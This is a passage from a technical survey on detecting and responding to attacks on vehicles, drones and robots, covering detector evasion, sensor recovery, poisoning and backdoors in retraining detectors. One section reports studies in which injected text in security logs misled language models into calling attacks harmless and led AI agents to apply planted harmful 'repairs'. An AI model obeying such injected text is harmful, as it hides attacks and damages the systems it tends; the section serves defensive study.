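### Detecting the evasion itself

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani leave the original detector unchanged and add a second one, called Maverick, that looks for signs of evasion. Maverick works with detectors made of many decision trees, 254 in their tests. Each tree applies a series of checks to a message until it reaches an end point, or leaf, and the detector combines the results from all the leaves reached. Each message therefore produces a list of 254 leaves, one per tree.

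Similar messages tend to produce similar lists. Enough trees may classify an altered message as harmless to decide the overall result, but the combination of leaves it reaches is often unusual. With only three trees, for example, harmless messages might usually end at leaves 4, 7 and 2 or at leaves 5, 7 and 3. A message that ends at leaves 4, 1 and 3 could also be classified as harmless, even though no correctly classified training message produced that combination.

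An earlier method compared each new list with all the stored ones, which took 6 to 32 milliseconds per message. Maverick instead trains an autoencoder on the lists from correctly classified messages and uses the reconstruction error as an evasion score. Scoring a message takes 56 to 74 microseconds on a laptop processor, within the 112 microseconds available on a full bus. An ordinary ECU would probably be slower, and the researchers acknowledge that the autoencoder needs a fair amount of memory.

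Maverick distinguished altered from unaltered messages with 100% accuracy on CIC-IoV-2024 and 99.9% on HCRL-CAN-FD. It also identified the type of attack with 93% and 100% accuracy respectively, which would help an analyst work out what the attacker was trying to do. Performance stayed the same when the share of altered messages was varied between 0 and 10%.

The base rate is a problem here as well. On HCRL-CAN-FD, Maverick wrongly flagged an average of 0.1% of unaltered messages. At 2,000 messages a second, that is 7,200 false flags an hour, so Maverick's score would need the same grouping and supporting evidence as any other score. The original detectors also made almost no mistakes on these two datasets, which suggests that harmless messages and attacks were unusually easy to tell apart. An attack message would then have to be changed a lot to pass as harmless, which may make it easier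 to recognise as strange.

The attacker in these tests knew what type of detector the car used and which features it examined, but was not trying to deceive Maverick. An attacker who knew about Maverick could look for changes that produce both a harmless verdict and a familiar combination of leaves. That is probably harder than fooling the original detector alone, but researchers would have to test Maverick against such an attacker to find out how much harder.

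## Responding to an alarm

The detector in the last section's example raised about 100 false alarms and 10 true ones a day. If every alarm stopped a car, the fleet would make about 100 unnecessary stops a day, some of them in fast traffic, which could do more harm than the attacks. The response must therefore depend on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a mistake could do.

### What each response needs and what a mistake costs

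| Response | Confidence needed | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Record the event and save recent data | Very low | A little memory and some privacy |
| Ask the machine for more data | Low | Mobile data and analysts' time |
| Ignore one sensor | Moderate, with evidence of which sensor is false | Less accurate estimates and less redundancy |
| Isolate a network segment | High if it carries safety functions | Lost functions: a nuisance for infotainment, dangerous for brakes |
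| Switch to a backup | Moderate if the backup is nearly as good | Poorer performance |
| Slow down | Moderate | Delay, and some risk from traffic behind |
| Stop safely | Low in a warehouse, high on a motorway | From a few lost seconds to a collision |
| Alert the fleet | Moderate for a warning, very high for an automatic command | The same mistake in thousands of machines |

A simple calculation gives a rough threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is true, *L* the loss that the response would prevent, and *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding is better than doing nothing if *pL* is greater than *(1 − p)C*, which means

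*p > C / (C + L)*

Suppose that pausing a warehouse robot costs 1 unit if the alarm is false and saves 50 if it is true. Pausing is worthwhile if the alarm has more than about a 2% chance of being true. If stopping a car in a live lane costs 500 for a false alarm and saves 1,000 for a true one, the threshold is about 33%. An alarm with a 9% chance of being true should therefore stop the robot but not the car. These figures are invented, and engineers would struggle to estimate real ones, but even rough estimates can rule out some responses.

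*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) finds a similar pattern for a system that can wait, defend itself or reset. If failed intrusion attempts do no harm, the best policy is to reset when resetting carries a low penalty, to defend when only defending does, and to wait when both penalties are high. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), a study of industrial control systems, penalises the defending software for every reset so that it does not learn to restart equipment needlessly.

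### On a motorway, in the air and in a warehouse

A car whose position estimate may be wrong cannot easily stop safely. Braking gently from 100 km/h, at 3 m/s², takes about 9 seconds and 129 m. If its heading is off by one degree, the car ends up more than 2 m to the side, possibly in another lane. Braking at 8 m/s² shortens the distance to 48 m and reduces the sideways error to 0.8 m, but gives the driver behind much less time to react.

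To stop within its lane, the car needs at least one trusted measurement of its position in it. The vehicle in the LD3 test could do this because its camera still detected the lane markings. If the camera is also in doubt, the least bad option is probably to brake along the last trusted path with the hazard lights on, and to hand over to the driver if there is one.

A drone cannot safely switch off its motors in the air. Hovering drains the battery and depends on a position estimate, and restarting the flight computer would interrupt the controller that keeps the aircraft stable. Flying home, a common response to a fault, is a poor response to satellite spoofing because the route home depends on the false position. Holding altitude with other sensors can give the drone more time, but it still needs somewhere safe to land.

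A warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s can stop within about a metre, so it can stop before anyone investigates the alarm. Stopping is less safe if the robot is holding a heavy load above someone, and more disruptive if it blocks the only aisle.

### Recovering from a false sensor

To recover, a machine has to identify the sensor giving false data, remove its influence, estimate the true state from the other sensors, and decide whether to keep operating. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán) combines the first three steps.

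The method uses a detector tuned to a false-positive rate below 5%, with an assumed miss rate of 30% for false readings. Suppose a sensor has a 1% chance of being under attack. With error rates of 5% and 30%, one alert raises that probability to 12%, a second to 66% and a third to 97%, if the alerts are independent. In practice, one alert often leads to another even without an attack, so the method uses different error rates depending on whether the previous step also produced an alert.

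The pattern of alerts helps to identify which sensor is giving false readings. One simulated cart, which balances a pole, has a wheel encoder, a camera and an inertial unit. The encoder and camera contribute to the estimated position, and the encoder and inertial unit contribute to the estimated speed. Alerts on position and speed together point to the encoder, because false readings from it alone would explain both.

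The suspected sensor's false readings have already distorted the state estimate, so switching the sensor off is not enough. The software keeps a short history of readings and estimates, which it uses to go back to an earlier point and recalculate the state without that sensor.

Andersson and Dán compared their method with several alternatives, all of which let the pole fall in all 50 simulations of each longer attack. One alternative ignored every sensor after an alarm and relied on predictions. It failed because its predictions drifted, even though the researchers supplied the time at which the attack ended. Ignoring every sensor is therefore a poor default when some are still reliable.

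When attacks on two sensors overlapped, small test movements helped the software treat the encoder as reliable again sooner after the attack on it ended. The method assumes that the attacker cannot alter the commands or the recovery software, so it does not cover attacks like the one on the robot arm.

*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) presents two methods that recover a machine's exact state even when an attacker controls more than half of its sensors, provided certain mathematical conditions hold. These guarantees depend on how well the conditions match the real machine.

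*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two controllers. The normal controller carries out the mission, and a recovery controller takes over after an alarm to bring the drone to a safe state. In the paper's example, false satellite signals make a drone appear too high, so it starts to descend. The recovery controller replaces the false altitude with predictions from a physical model and steers the drone back up.

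One version of the controller treats all sensor readings as false and uses only predictions. It returned the drone to a safe altitude faster than two earlier methods. A second version, which also uses the sensors that still seem reliable, brought the drone closer to the middle of the safe range.

In both versions, mission planners must choose a safe destination in advance. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose using a language model to choose one during the flight, for example by picking an empty roof rather than a crowded one in the camera image. Because the model might choose somewhere unsafe or out of reach, they plan to have a separate program check its choice. They have not yet evaluated the design.

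After an alarm, whether a vehicle or robot can continue its task depends on what its remaining sensors can support. A delivery drone that has lost satellite positioning might still be able to land by camera but not find the customer's address. A drone in a swarm also has to rejoin the others. *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) presents a controller that guides a drone around unsafe zones and back to a defined region, after which the drone resumes the coordinated mission. The controller does not yet fully address collisions when several drones recover at once.

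### Fallback software and gradual intervention

Software tampering is simpler to respond to because the machine can keep a clean copy of its software. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) describes a test of this on the QCar, a small self-driving research vehicle. The car's computer regularly calculates fingerprints of its object-recognition files and compares them with trusted values. If they differ, the computer switches to backup software and restores the original files.

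The checks detected every change at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 m/s. In one timed case, detection took 0.030 seconds and restoring the files took 0.002 seconds. In another test, the car kept driving after the tampering and stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds later.

The checks ran only every 1, 3 or 5 seconds, so the detection time of 0.030 seconds is not typical. With five seconds between checks, a change goes unnoticed for 2.5 seconds on average. A car at 100 km/h travels 69 m in that time. Tsai and colleagues suggest checking only safety-critical files in a full-size car, with extra checks after events such as updates and restarts.

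An automatic switch makes sense here because a changed fingerprint is strong evidence, whereas anomaly scores are usually weaker evidence. The same team trained classifiers to detect a laser blinding the car's depth camera, and about 20% of the best classifier's alarms were false, even though nearly half of the samples came from attacks.

With weaker evidence, a car can intervene gradually. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, developed a system called RAIL that combines three warning signs: a mismatch between the planned and actual curve of the car's path, a short time to collision, and unusual lidar readings. Each sign *r* runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight *w*:

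*risk = 1 − (1 − w₁r₁)(1 − w₂r₂)(1 − w₃r₃)*

The weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and RAIL intervenes if the risk exceeds 0.3. A path mismatch of 0.8 and a collision sign of 0.5 give a risk of 0.39, so RAIL intervenes. Unusual lidar readings alone cannot raise the risk above 0.3, so RAIL does not intervene unless another sign adds to the risk.

RAIL then chooses a safety function, such as a speed cap or extra braking, and blends that function's command with the driving software's. For example, if the driving software's command is 40% of full steering, the safety function's is 10%, and the two are weighted equally, the car steers at 25%. The safety function's weight grows with the risk, and a human can override the system at any time.

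In the MetaDrive simulator, Wasif and colleagues compared RAIL with earlier human-supervised methods, including one called HAIM-DRL.

| Result | Altered commands: RAIL | Altered commands: HAIM-DRL | Lidar phantom: RAIL | Lidar phantom: HAIM-DRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips completed safely | 68% | 62% | 80% | 77% |
| Attacked trips with a human takeover | 37% | 74% | 3% | 17% |
| Attacked trips with a crash or road departure | 34% | 65% | 11% | 20% |

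The reduction in takeovers is large, but HAIM-DRL's rates of safe and failed trips under altered commands add up to 127% in the table, so they presumably cover different sets of trips. The simulated attacker also altered the commands before they reached RAIL's safety functions, which could then correct them. A forged message sent straight to the brake ECU would bypass that correction.

### Following one alert through a VSOC

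Suppose a car's wheel speeds don't match its accelerometer readings for 40 seconds. The car saves a minute of bus traffic and sends 30 security events to the VSOC. The VSOC's software merges the events into one case because they share a vehicle, type and time. It keeps the originals, since small differences between them may matter later.

The early steps resemble those in an ordinary security centre. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) divides them into filtering alerts, prioritising them, linking related ones and helping the analyst. One group of analysts first assesses the alerts, then passes serious cases to a second group for investigation.

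An analyst next searches for the same event in similar cars. If 300 cars on one snowy road had reported it that morning, wheel slip would be the likely cause. If the reports had started with a software update, the analyst would mainly suspect the update. The search finds five other cars in three countries, and all six cars have the same insurer's tracking device plugged into the diagnostic port.

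An alarm alone does not prove an attack, because a faulty device can also disturb the bus. *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bulusu, 2025) distinguishes natural faults, attacks, and mismatches between a machine and the model its software uses. For instance, a drone carrying a heavier load than its software assumes can become unstable even though every part works and nobody has interfered.

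The saved recording contains extra wheel-speed messages between the genuine ones, which a worn wheel sensor would not produce. The insurer's server log shows that one unfamiliar account contacted all six devices shortly before the events. Together, these records make an attack much more likely than a fault. Without them, the analyst would have to guess. Bulusu lists poor visibility across software and physical behaviour as one of the field's four main gaps.

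*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026), a study of general computer networks, lists six stages of response: containment, assessment, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, strengthening the system and restoring service. In the example, the team first tells the gateways in the six cars to block messages from the devices, which limits the harm without erasing anything. The team then copies the cars' security memories, the recording and the server logs before anyone resets an ECU, because a reset could destroy traces of the attack.

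The insurer closes the account and repairs its service. The carmaker writes a gateway rule that rejects wheel-speed messages from the diagnostic port, tests it on a bench, and installs it in a few hundred cars before sending it to the rest. As in the Jeep case, the change on the server takes effect long before the last car has its update. The team also files any reports the law requires and labels the recording for future training sets.

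### A multi-agent proposal for V2X messages

A VSOC is far too slow to judge a warning that the car ahead is braking hard. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, August 2026) proposes dividing the decision between software agents in the car, at the roadside and in the cloud. It bases the time limits on the 100 milliseconds between a car's regular safety messages.

The agent in the car has 10 milliseconds to choose one of four actions. It accepts a message that passes all checks and drops one with a clear defect, such as an expired timestamp. It quarantines a suspicious message while the car works with a safe assumption. If it cannot classify a message, it escalates it to the roadside agent. When in doubt, it escalates, because dropping a genuine emergency warning could cause a crash.

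The roadside agent has up to 50 milliseconds to decide and can compare observations from several vehicles. It accepts a suspicious but urgent message only if at least one independent vehicle confirms the hazard. Otherwise it drops the message and warns the car that asked. The cloud agent updates the detection models over minutes or hours and takes no part in individual decisions. Where there is no roadside unit, the car quarantines doubtful messages and shares its observations with nearby vehicles.

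Medam did not simulate or test any of this, so the time limits are design targets. The rule for urgent messages could let two colluding vehicles confirm each other's false warning. Under the same rule, the roadside agent may drop a real warning for lack of confirmation if only one car has seen the hazard, which is when the other cars most need the warning.

Automatic decisions also raise the legal question of what a system may do without human approval. Medam argues that no current automotive security standard settles this. Early systems might therefore be allowed only to escalate messages, which would make them safer to introduce but too slow to stop many attacks.

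### Triggering false alarms to stop machines

An automatic response gives attackers a new target. If a car stops whenever an unknown identifier appears on its bus, an attacker can stop it without forging a braking request. In a warehouse, one compromised robot could halt hundreds of others by falsely reporting an attack, if the fleet software acts on the report.

The main safeguard is to limit what any single source of evidence can trigger. A message from the infotainment network might be enough to start a recording, but stopping the car on the road would also require evidence from a sensor that the network cannot influence. Escalating in steps also helps, because a driver or operator may notice a false alarm while the car is only slowing down. Fleet software can stop the robots near a suspected one and ask a person before stopping the rest.

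A limit on automatic stops is harder to design. If fifty cars try to stop within ten minutes, the cause may be a real attack on the fleet or someone deliberately triggering false alarms. Blocking further stops would be dangerous in a real attack, but so would letting someone keep stopping cars with false alarms. Carmakers could reduce the problem by choosing a response that is tolerable in both cases, such as slowing the cars and switching off their remote functions.

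Researchers should also count unnecessary responses when they test such systems. In the RAIL experiment, a lidar attack counted as successful only if the car crashed or left the road. An attack that made the car brake hard for a phantom obstacle and then drive on would count as a failure, even though the attacker may have wanted the car to brake.

False alarms also take up analysts' time, and many security centres are turning to language models for help.

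### Language models that read manipulated logs

Security logs contain text written by attackers, such as the username in a failed login or the address in a web request. In a vehicle fleet, such text could also include account names and the names of paired phones and ROS 2 nodes. A language model that reads the log may mistake this text for an instruction or a trusted comment. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that designers should treat logs as untrusted input for this reason.

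In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how misleading text affects GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They added such text to 120 synthetic records of attacks on ordinary computer systems, then asked the model to classify each record, summarise it or recommend a response. The table shows how often the text misled the model, averaged over four kinds of manipulation.

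| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% |
| Fields marked, suspicious phrases removed | 11% | 19% | 9% |
| Fields marked, answers limited to fixed choices | 12% | 16% | 8% |

These averages understate the danger, because an attacker can choose the kind of text that works best. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification. False claims of authority made the model classify 68% of attacks as harmless when it had no defence, and 15% when the fields were marked. Text that imitated the structure of the log spoiled 96% of undefended summaries, usually by making the model omit the attack or play it down. The best defence against such text still failed in 27% of cases.

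The risk grows when a model can act on what it reads. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. The simulated attacker had no special access, but caused errors whose log entries contained a plausible false explanation and a harmful "repair", such as installing an old, vulnerable version of a program. These errors could also trigger the alarm that started the agent.

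The agents chose the harmful repair in about 90% of 180 trials (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1). In a separate test, ordinary attempts to override the agent's instructions all failed, so a developer who tested only those would have concluded that the agent was safe. Today's models are much more capable than the ones in both studies and may resist better, but that needs testing.

Pasquini and colleagues built a defence that keeps the attacker's text away from the model. Before deployment, software sends a harmless marker through every input it can find and records which log fields the marker appears in. During operation, it replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User 12". In their tests, this blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work, but the software can miss some inputs, which leaves them unprotected.

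The method suits fault diagnosis because text from users rarely explains a fault, but in a security investigation that text may be the evidence. A VSOC could give the model the labels and let human analysts read the original text. Most vehicle data are numbers, which makes it harder to insert misleading instructions, but forged numbers can still mislead the model about what the car did.

For serious alerts, Pandey and Bhujang recommend treating the model's answer as advice. They would also require the model to cite the log fields behind any judgement that an event is harmless, and would let it recommend doing nothing only if software can check that evidence.

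*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a way to test such a model before deployment. Each system receives the same alert and search tools, runs its own searches, then escalates or dismisses the alert with a justification. The test software compares the decision with a hidden correct answer and records every step. If testers added misleading text to some logs, as an attacker might, the record would help them find out whether the model dismissed an alert because of sound evidence or because of that text.

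## Protecting a detector that retrains on its own machine's data

Many detectors keep learning after installation to adapt to changes in temperature, wear and new software. But retraining also lets an attacker who is already inside the machine influence what counts as normal.

*Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists several ways to retrain a detector, including starting from scratch on recent data, making small updates to the existing model, and learning from labels the detector assigns itself. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) notes that reliable labels are scarce because getting them in time is often impractical or impossible. Detectors like those in *ACORN-IDS* (2026) therefore adapt to changes in normal behaviour by retraining on new harmless data. But nobody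 checks a car's messages one by one, so in practice "harmless" often means that the detector raised no alarm. An attacker who avoids alarms can then get their own messages into the training data.

### Slow-drift poisoning

Suppose a detector keeps a running mean *m* of some reading. After each new reading *x*, it moves the mean by 1% of the deviation:

*new m = m + 0.01 (x − m)*

A detector might update its mean after each reading and raise an alarm if a reading is more than 3 units from that mean. An attacker who controls the readings can keep each one 2.9 units above the current mean. If each reading moves the mean by 1% of that gap, or 0.029 units, 1,000 readings raise it by 29 units without an alarm. At ten readings a second, this takes 100 seconds.

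A second detector, with its mean frozen at the original value, catches the attack almost immediately. The table assumes an original mean of 50.

| Reading | Value | Deviation from the moving mean | Deviation from the frozen mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 52.90 | 2.9 | 2.90 |
| 4th | 52.99 | 2.9 | 2.99 |
| 5th | 53.02 | 2.9 | 3.02 (alarm) |
| 100th | 55.77 | 2.9 | 5.77 |
| 1,000th | 81.87 | 2.9 | 31.87 |

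Making the first detector learn more slowly delays the attacker but doesn't stop them. If it moves the mean by only 0.1% of each deviation, the same shift takes 10,000 readings. The detector also becomes worse at following legitimate change. Suppose a warming engine raises the value by 0.02 units per reading. The mean of the 1% detector settles 2 units behind, which triggers no alarm. The mean of the 0.1% detector falls more than 3 units behind after about 160 readings, which triggers a false alarm. However, the 1% detector raises no alarm for any steady rise of up to 0.03 units per reading, even if an attacker causes it.

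The attacker's influence also depends on how much of the data they control. If nine in ten readings are genuine and stay at 50, those readings pull the mean back towards 50, and the attacker can hold it only about 0.3 units too high. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) proves that such a limit exists for a similar detector of attacks on web servers. In its experiments, an attacker needed to control 5–20% of the traffic to succeed. The limit offers little protection against a masquerade attack on a car, because the forged messages replace the genuine ones and the attacker supplies every reading of that signal.

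Neural networks may be harder to shift with poisoned data than a simple mean. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested poisoning attacks on autoencoders that keep learning from industrial control system data, and found them more robust than the learned models used for malware and images. One possible reason is that such an autoencoder learns how many physical signals relate to each other, so an attacker would have to change several of them consistently, while a compromised sensor gives control of only one.

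### The price of a frozen detector

Retraining is needed because freezing a detector has drawbacks. Kneib, Schell and Huth (2019) measured these on a real car in *On the Robustness of Signal Characteristic-Based Sender Identification*. The researchers, from Bosch and its engineering subsidiary, used Scission, a detector that identifies the sender of each CAN message from its voltages. They recorded more than 80,000 messages from a Fiat 500 with six ECUs on the bus, in summer and winter, at temperatures from 0 to 36 °C. In the 19 weeks between the two sets of recordings, a workshop replaced the battery and the radiator fan.

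A model trained once, on the first 200 messages from each ECU, identified the correct sender for 91.23% of later messages. A detector that flagged every mismatch would have wrongly flagged almost 9% of harmless messages, or about 175 a second on a bus carrying 2,000 messages a second. Scission avoids most of these false alarms by flagging a message only if the model gives the expected sender a very low probability and another sender a very high one. But the model was not updated as the car changed, and its predictions became less confident, so it also missed more attacks, detecting only 76.83%. Training on five times as many messages at the start hardly helped.

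Scission updated its model of an electronic control unit (ECU) with 16 messages whenever its confidence in that ECU fell below a set level. These updates raised correct identification to 99.98% and detection to 99.74%, with no false alarms.

An attacker might contribute to these updates, so for gradual changes Kneib and colleagues used only messages that the existing model had classified with high confidence. After the repair no messages qualified, so they proposed that the ECUs briefly authenticate some messages with a cryptographic code. For the Fiat, 16 such messages per ECU would raise the bus load by about 2 percentage points for one second. Authenticating all traffic permanently would need 130% of the bus's capacity.

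Like the alarm limit in the worked example, the high-confidence rule accepts data that are only slightly wrong. Authentication is a stronger safeguard, but it covers a message's contents and not the voltages the detector measures. The researchers did not test either safeguard against an attacker trying to poison the updates.

### Corrupted voltage fingerprints

Bhatia, Kumar and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evading Voltage-Based Intrusion Detection on Automotive CAN* that an attacker could evade a voltage detector that retrains on its own vehicle's data. They note that one voltage detector tolerates temperature changes of only about 6 °C and another about 10 °C, so these detectors need frequent retraining, perhaps every day. The attack requires two compromised ECUs on the same bus as the ECU the attacker wants to impersonate.

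While the detector retrains, one compromised unit, helped by the other, adds its own voltage to part of the real unit's messages. The detector learns the mixed voltage as the real unit's fingerprint. Later, the two compromised units produce a similar mixture around a forged message, which the detector attributes to the real unit. The attacker increases the distortion in small steps and lets the detector retrain at each one, as in slow-drift poisoning. This takes seconds if the detector learns continuously and days if it retrains daily.

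The researchers tested the attack against Scission and Viden on a laboratory bus and on three buses in two cars. The paper's headline result is that at least 90% of impersonation attempts succeeded against both detectors. But in the detailed results, the success rate reached 100% against Viden and at most 90% against Scission, with only 76% on the busiest bus.

Forged messages can do harm before Scission raises an alarm, even if only 76% of them look trustworthy. Scission adds 4 to a counter for each suspicious message, subtracts 1 for each trustworthy one, and raises an alarm when the counter exceeds 200. If 24% of the forged messages look suspicious, the counter rises by 0.2 per message on average and reaches 200 after about 1,000 messages, which takes ten seconds for a brake message sent every 10 ms. If fewer than 20% look suspicious, the counter tends to stay near zero. In one of the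 cars, the researchers displayed false engine speeds on the dashboard without triggering an alarm from Scission.

The attack also gets around the usual defences against poisoning. Many of them discard outliers on the assumption that most of the training data are clean, but the attacker distorted 60–87% of the real unit's messages. Authentication does not help either, because the real unit sent those messages with valid codes. The detector would therefore accept the distorted voltages as trusted training data.

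The attack deceives only detectors that use voltages, and Bhatia and colleagues did not try to evade checks of timing or contents at the same time. They mention a detector called SIMPLE, which corrects its fingerprints for the measured temperature and supply voltage. If this correction makes retraining unnecessary, the attack has no retraining data to corrupt. Wear and firmware updates are harder to correct for because no sensor measures them.

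### Random identifiers during retraining

To distort a message, an attacker has to transmit at exactly the same time as the real unit. Both must use the same identifier, because otherwise one of them has to wait. Bhatia and colleagues based a defence called RAID on this requirement. Whenever the detector retrains, every ECU switches to CAN's longer message format and fills the additional 18 bits of the identifier with random values. Receivers ignore these bits, but an attacker has to guess them. The chance of guessing right is 1 in 262,144 for each message, and Scission learns from 200 messages per ECU. The researchers calculated that RAID reduces the attack's success rate to zero.

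In simulations based on the recorded traffic, the longer messages raised the load by 7 percentage points on two of the car buses and by 13 points, from 61% to 74%, on the busiest. Each message also took 50 microseconds longer. The researchers consider this acceptable because messages still meet their deadlines at loads below 80%. The extra load lasts only as long as the retraining. RAID needs no secret keys, but it requires new software in every ECU whose fingerprint the detector learns, which may be hard to arrange in older cars with parts from many suppliers.

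Another approach is to make the measurement harder to falsify. *Two-Point Voltage Fingerprinting* (2021) proposes measuring each message at two points on the bus and learning the ratio between the two signals, which reflects the wiring between those points. It argues that measurements at a single point cannot protect against attackers who can influence the voltage a unit puts on the bus. Kneib and colleagues recorded one trip at two points, and the detector at one point caught two forged messages that the detector at the other missed.

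### Checking the hardware before retraining

In *CAN-LOC*, Levy, Shabtai and colleagues check the bus for foreign hardware before they let the detector learn. Connecting a device to a CAN bus slightly changes the bus's electrical properties, which changes the voltages of every existing ECU's messages. An autoencoder trained on the original bus can detect this even if the new device never transmits. The check runs when the car starts, while the known ECUs authenticate their messages for a few seconds. If it finds no foreign device, a second set of neural networks learns the ECUs' fingerprints and keeps updating them during the drive, without further authentication.

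On a laboratory bus with five legitimate units, the check detected every added or replaced device, with precision above 99%. It worked at temperatures from 0 to 60 °C, because a new device changed the voltages much more than temperature did. But eight of the nine bus layouts tested contained a foreign device, so precision in a real fleet could be much lower.

On a moving 2015 Honda Civic, the fingerprint networks identified the right sender 99.8% of the time over an hour. The networks labelled their own training data for each update, and Levy and colleagues report no test in which an attacker tried to corrupt those updates. They describe the 2021 attack as the work of an additional device. Bhatia and colleagues did use external devices as the attackers in their car tests, but these stood in for ECUs already in the car that an attacker has taken over remotely. A check for new hardware would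 not detect such ECUs. CAN-LOC is therefore a useful defence against someone who plugs a device into the diagnostic port, but not against the attack that Bhatia and colleagues were simulating.

Later reviews treat the problem as unsolved. *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025) lists the attack among the threats to CAN, and *SoK: Kicking CAN Down the Road* (2025) calls unsecured updates of voltage profiles "fertile ground" for poisoning.

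### Backdoors in anomaly detectors

Slow drift changes what a detector accepts in general, whereas a backdoor is meant to make it ignore attacks only when the data also contain a chosen pattern, the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) studied how to hide one particular attack by poisoning. To do this, the attacker needs to know in advance what readings the attack will produce. With a backdoor, the attacker can decide later which attack to hide.

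*Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of data poisoning on an autoencoder that monitors a water distribution network. The autoencoder learns from records of normal operation. Each record has 43 values, including the on/off states of twelve pumps and valves. The simulated attacker inserted records into the training data that had ordinary sensor values but a combination of pump and valve states that never occurs in practice. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct that combination well. During a later attack on the network, the attacker reported the same combination to the detector, which lowered the reconstruction error.

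The poisoned records made up 2–20% of the training data. The table shows how three versions of the backdoor affected the detector.

| Training data | Attacks with trigger detected | Attacks without trigger detected | Accuracy without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 58–60% | 93.6% |
| Random trigger | 45% | 46% | 91.8% |
| Trigger limited to one controller | 52% | 48% | 92.0% |
| Optimised trigger | 19% | 47% | 91.9% |

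The optimised trigger clearly worked as a backdoor. It hid two of the 14 attacks completely, although the detector still caught more than 80% of two others. The 19% figure averages the best results for each attack, and the effect varied a lot when the researchers repeated the training with different random choices. The two weaker versions were hardly backdoors, because the poisoned data had mostly made the detector worse overall, and it did about as badly without the trigger as with it.

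As a side effect, poisoning lowered the detection rate for ordinary attacks by more than ten points in all three versions. Accuracy fell by less than two points because most of the test data were harmless. A customer who checked only a newly trained detector's accuracy would probably miss the damage, but would have a good chance of noticing it by also testing the detector on stored attacks.

For such a backdoor to work in a vehicle, the attacker must get records into the training data, for example through a supplier that trains the detector or a compromised ECU whose data the detector learns from. The attacker must also control the trigger signals during the later attack, which is very difficult if the signals come from different ECUs. In the water network, a trigger limited to one controller achieved little. The trigger must not set off another detector, such as a check that compares the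 reported gear with the wheel speeds, and the backdoor must survive later retraining on clean data. The study does not test any of this on a vehicle, and a car's signals vary far more than those of a water network.

A simple rule would have exposed this particular trigger. Twelve pumps and valves, each either on or off, allow 4,096 combinations, but the clean training data contained only 88. Software could flag any other combination in training data or during operation, although it would also flag some unusual but legitimate states. Carmakers could write similar rules for combinations of gears, doors and driving modes.

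Subtler triggers are harder to find. *BACKTIME* (2024) planted backdoors in models that forecast several related signals. These models resemble the sequence models used on CAN data. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data were about as good as random guessing at finding the poisoned segments, with an AUC of around 0.5. *TimeGuard* (2026) proposes a defence that changes how the model is trained. Walita and colleagues discuss methods that examine a trained network for unusual internal activity or remove its least active neurons. Examining the activity might work for their detector, but removing neurons would probably damage it, because an autoencoder needs its few inner neurons to reconstruct anything.

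### Drift alarms and human approval

Many systems decide when to retrain by using a drift detector, which raises an alarm if the distribution of recent data differs from that of older data. Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, tested this approach with four small vehicles that park themselves with the help of seven cloud services. The anomaly detection system monitored the services' processor and memory use. A real software update reduced its F1 from 0.69 to 0.52. About ten minutes after the update, three statistical tests had all detected a change in the data, and the system recommended retraining. Retraining raised F1 to 0.65 on the new data.

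The system retrains only after an operator approves. It draws 60% of the training examples from new data and 40% from old data, which kept F1 at 0.69 on data from before the update. It treats every flagged anomaly as a false alarm unless an expert confirms it, and in the experiment this "expert" was software that always gave the correct answer. This rule is risky for security. Leaving unconfirmed cases out of training would be safer.

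A drift alarm is also a poor sign of poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisoned detectors for networks of connected devices while they were learning, and checked whether drift alarms coincided with the poisoned samples. They never did when the attacker had changed labels, and rarely did when the attacker had added noise. In one noise test, only one of 24 alarms did. Attackers can also target the drift detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the accompanying drift detectors, so a team has to test the two together.

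### A safer retraining procedure

The team should first choose periods when it has good reason to trust the machine, such as just after a workshop has verified the software on every ECU. During these periods, the ECUs can authenticate their messages and randomise their identifiers. The team should wait a few weeks before using the data, so that analysts have time to discover an attack and exclude the affected records. Some trusted older data should stay in the training set, as in the 60/40 mix.

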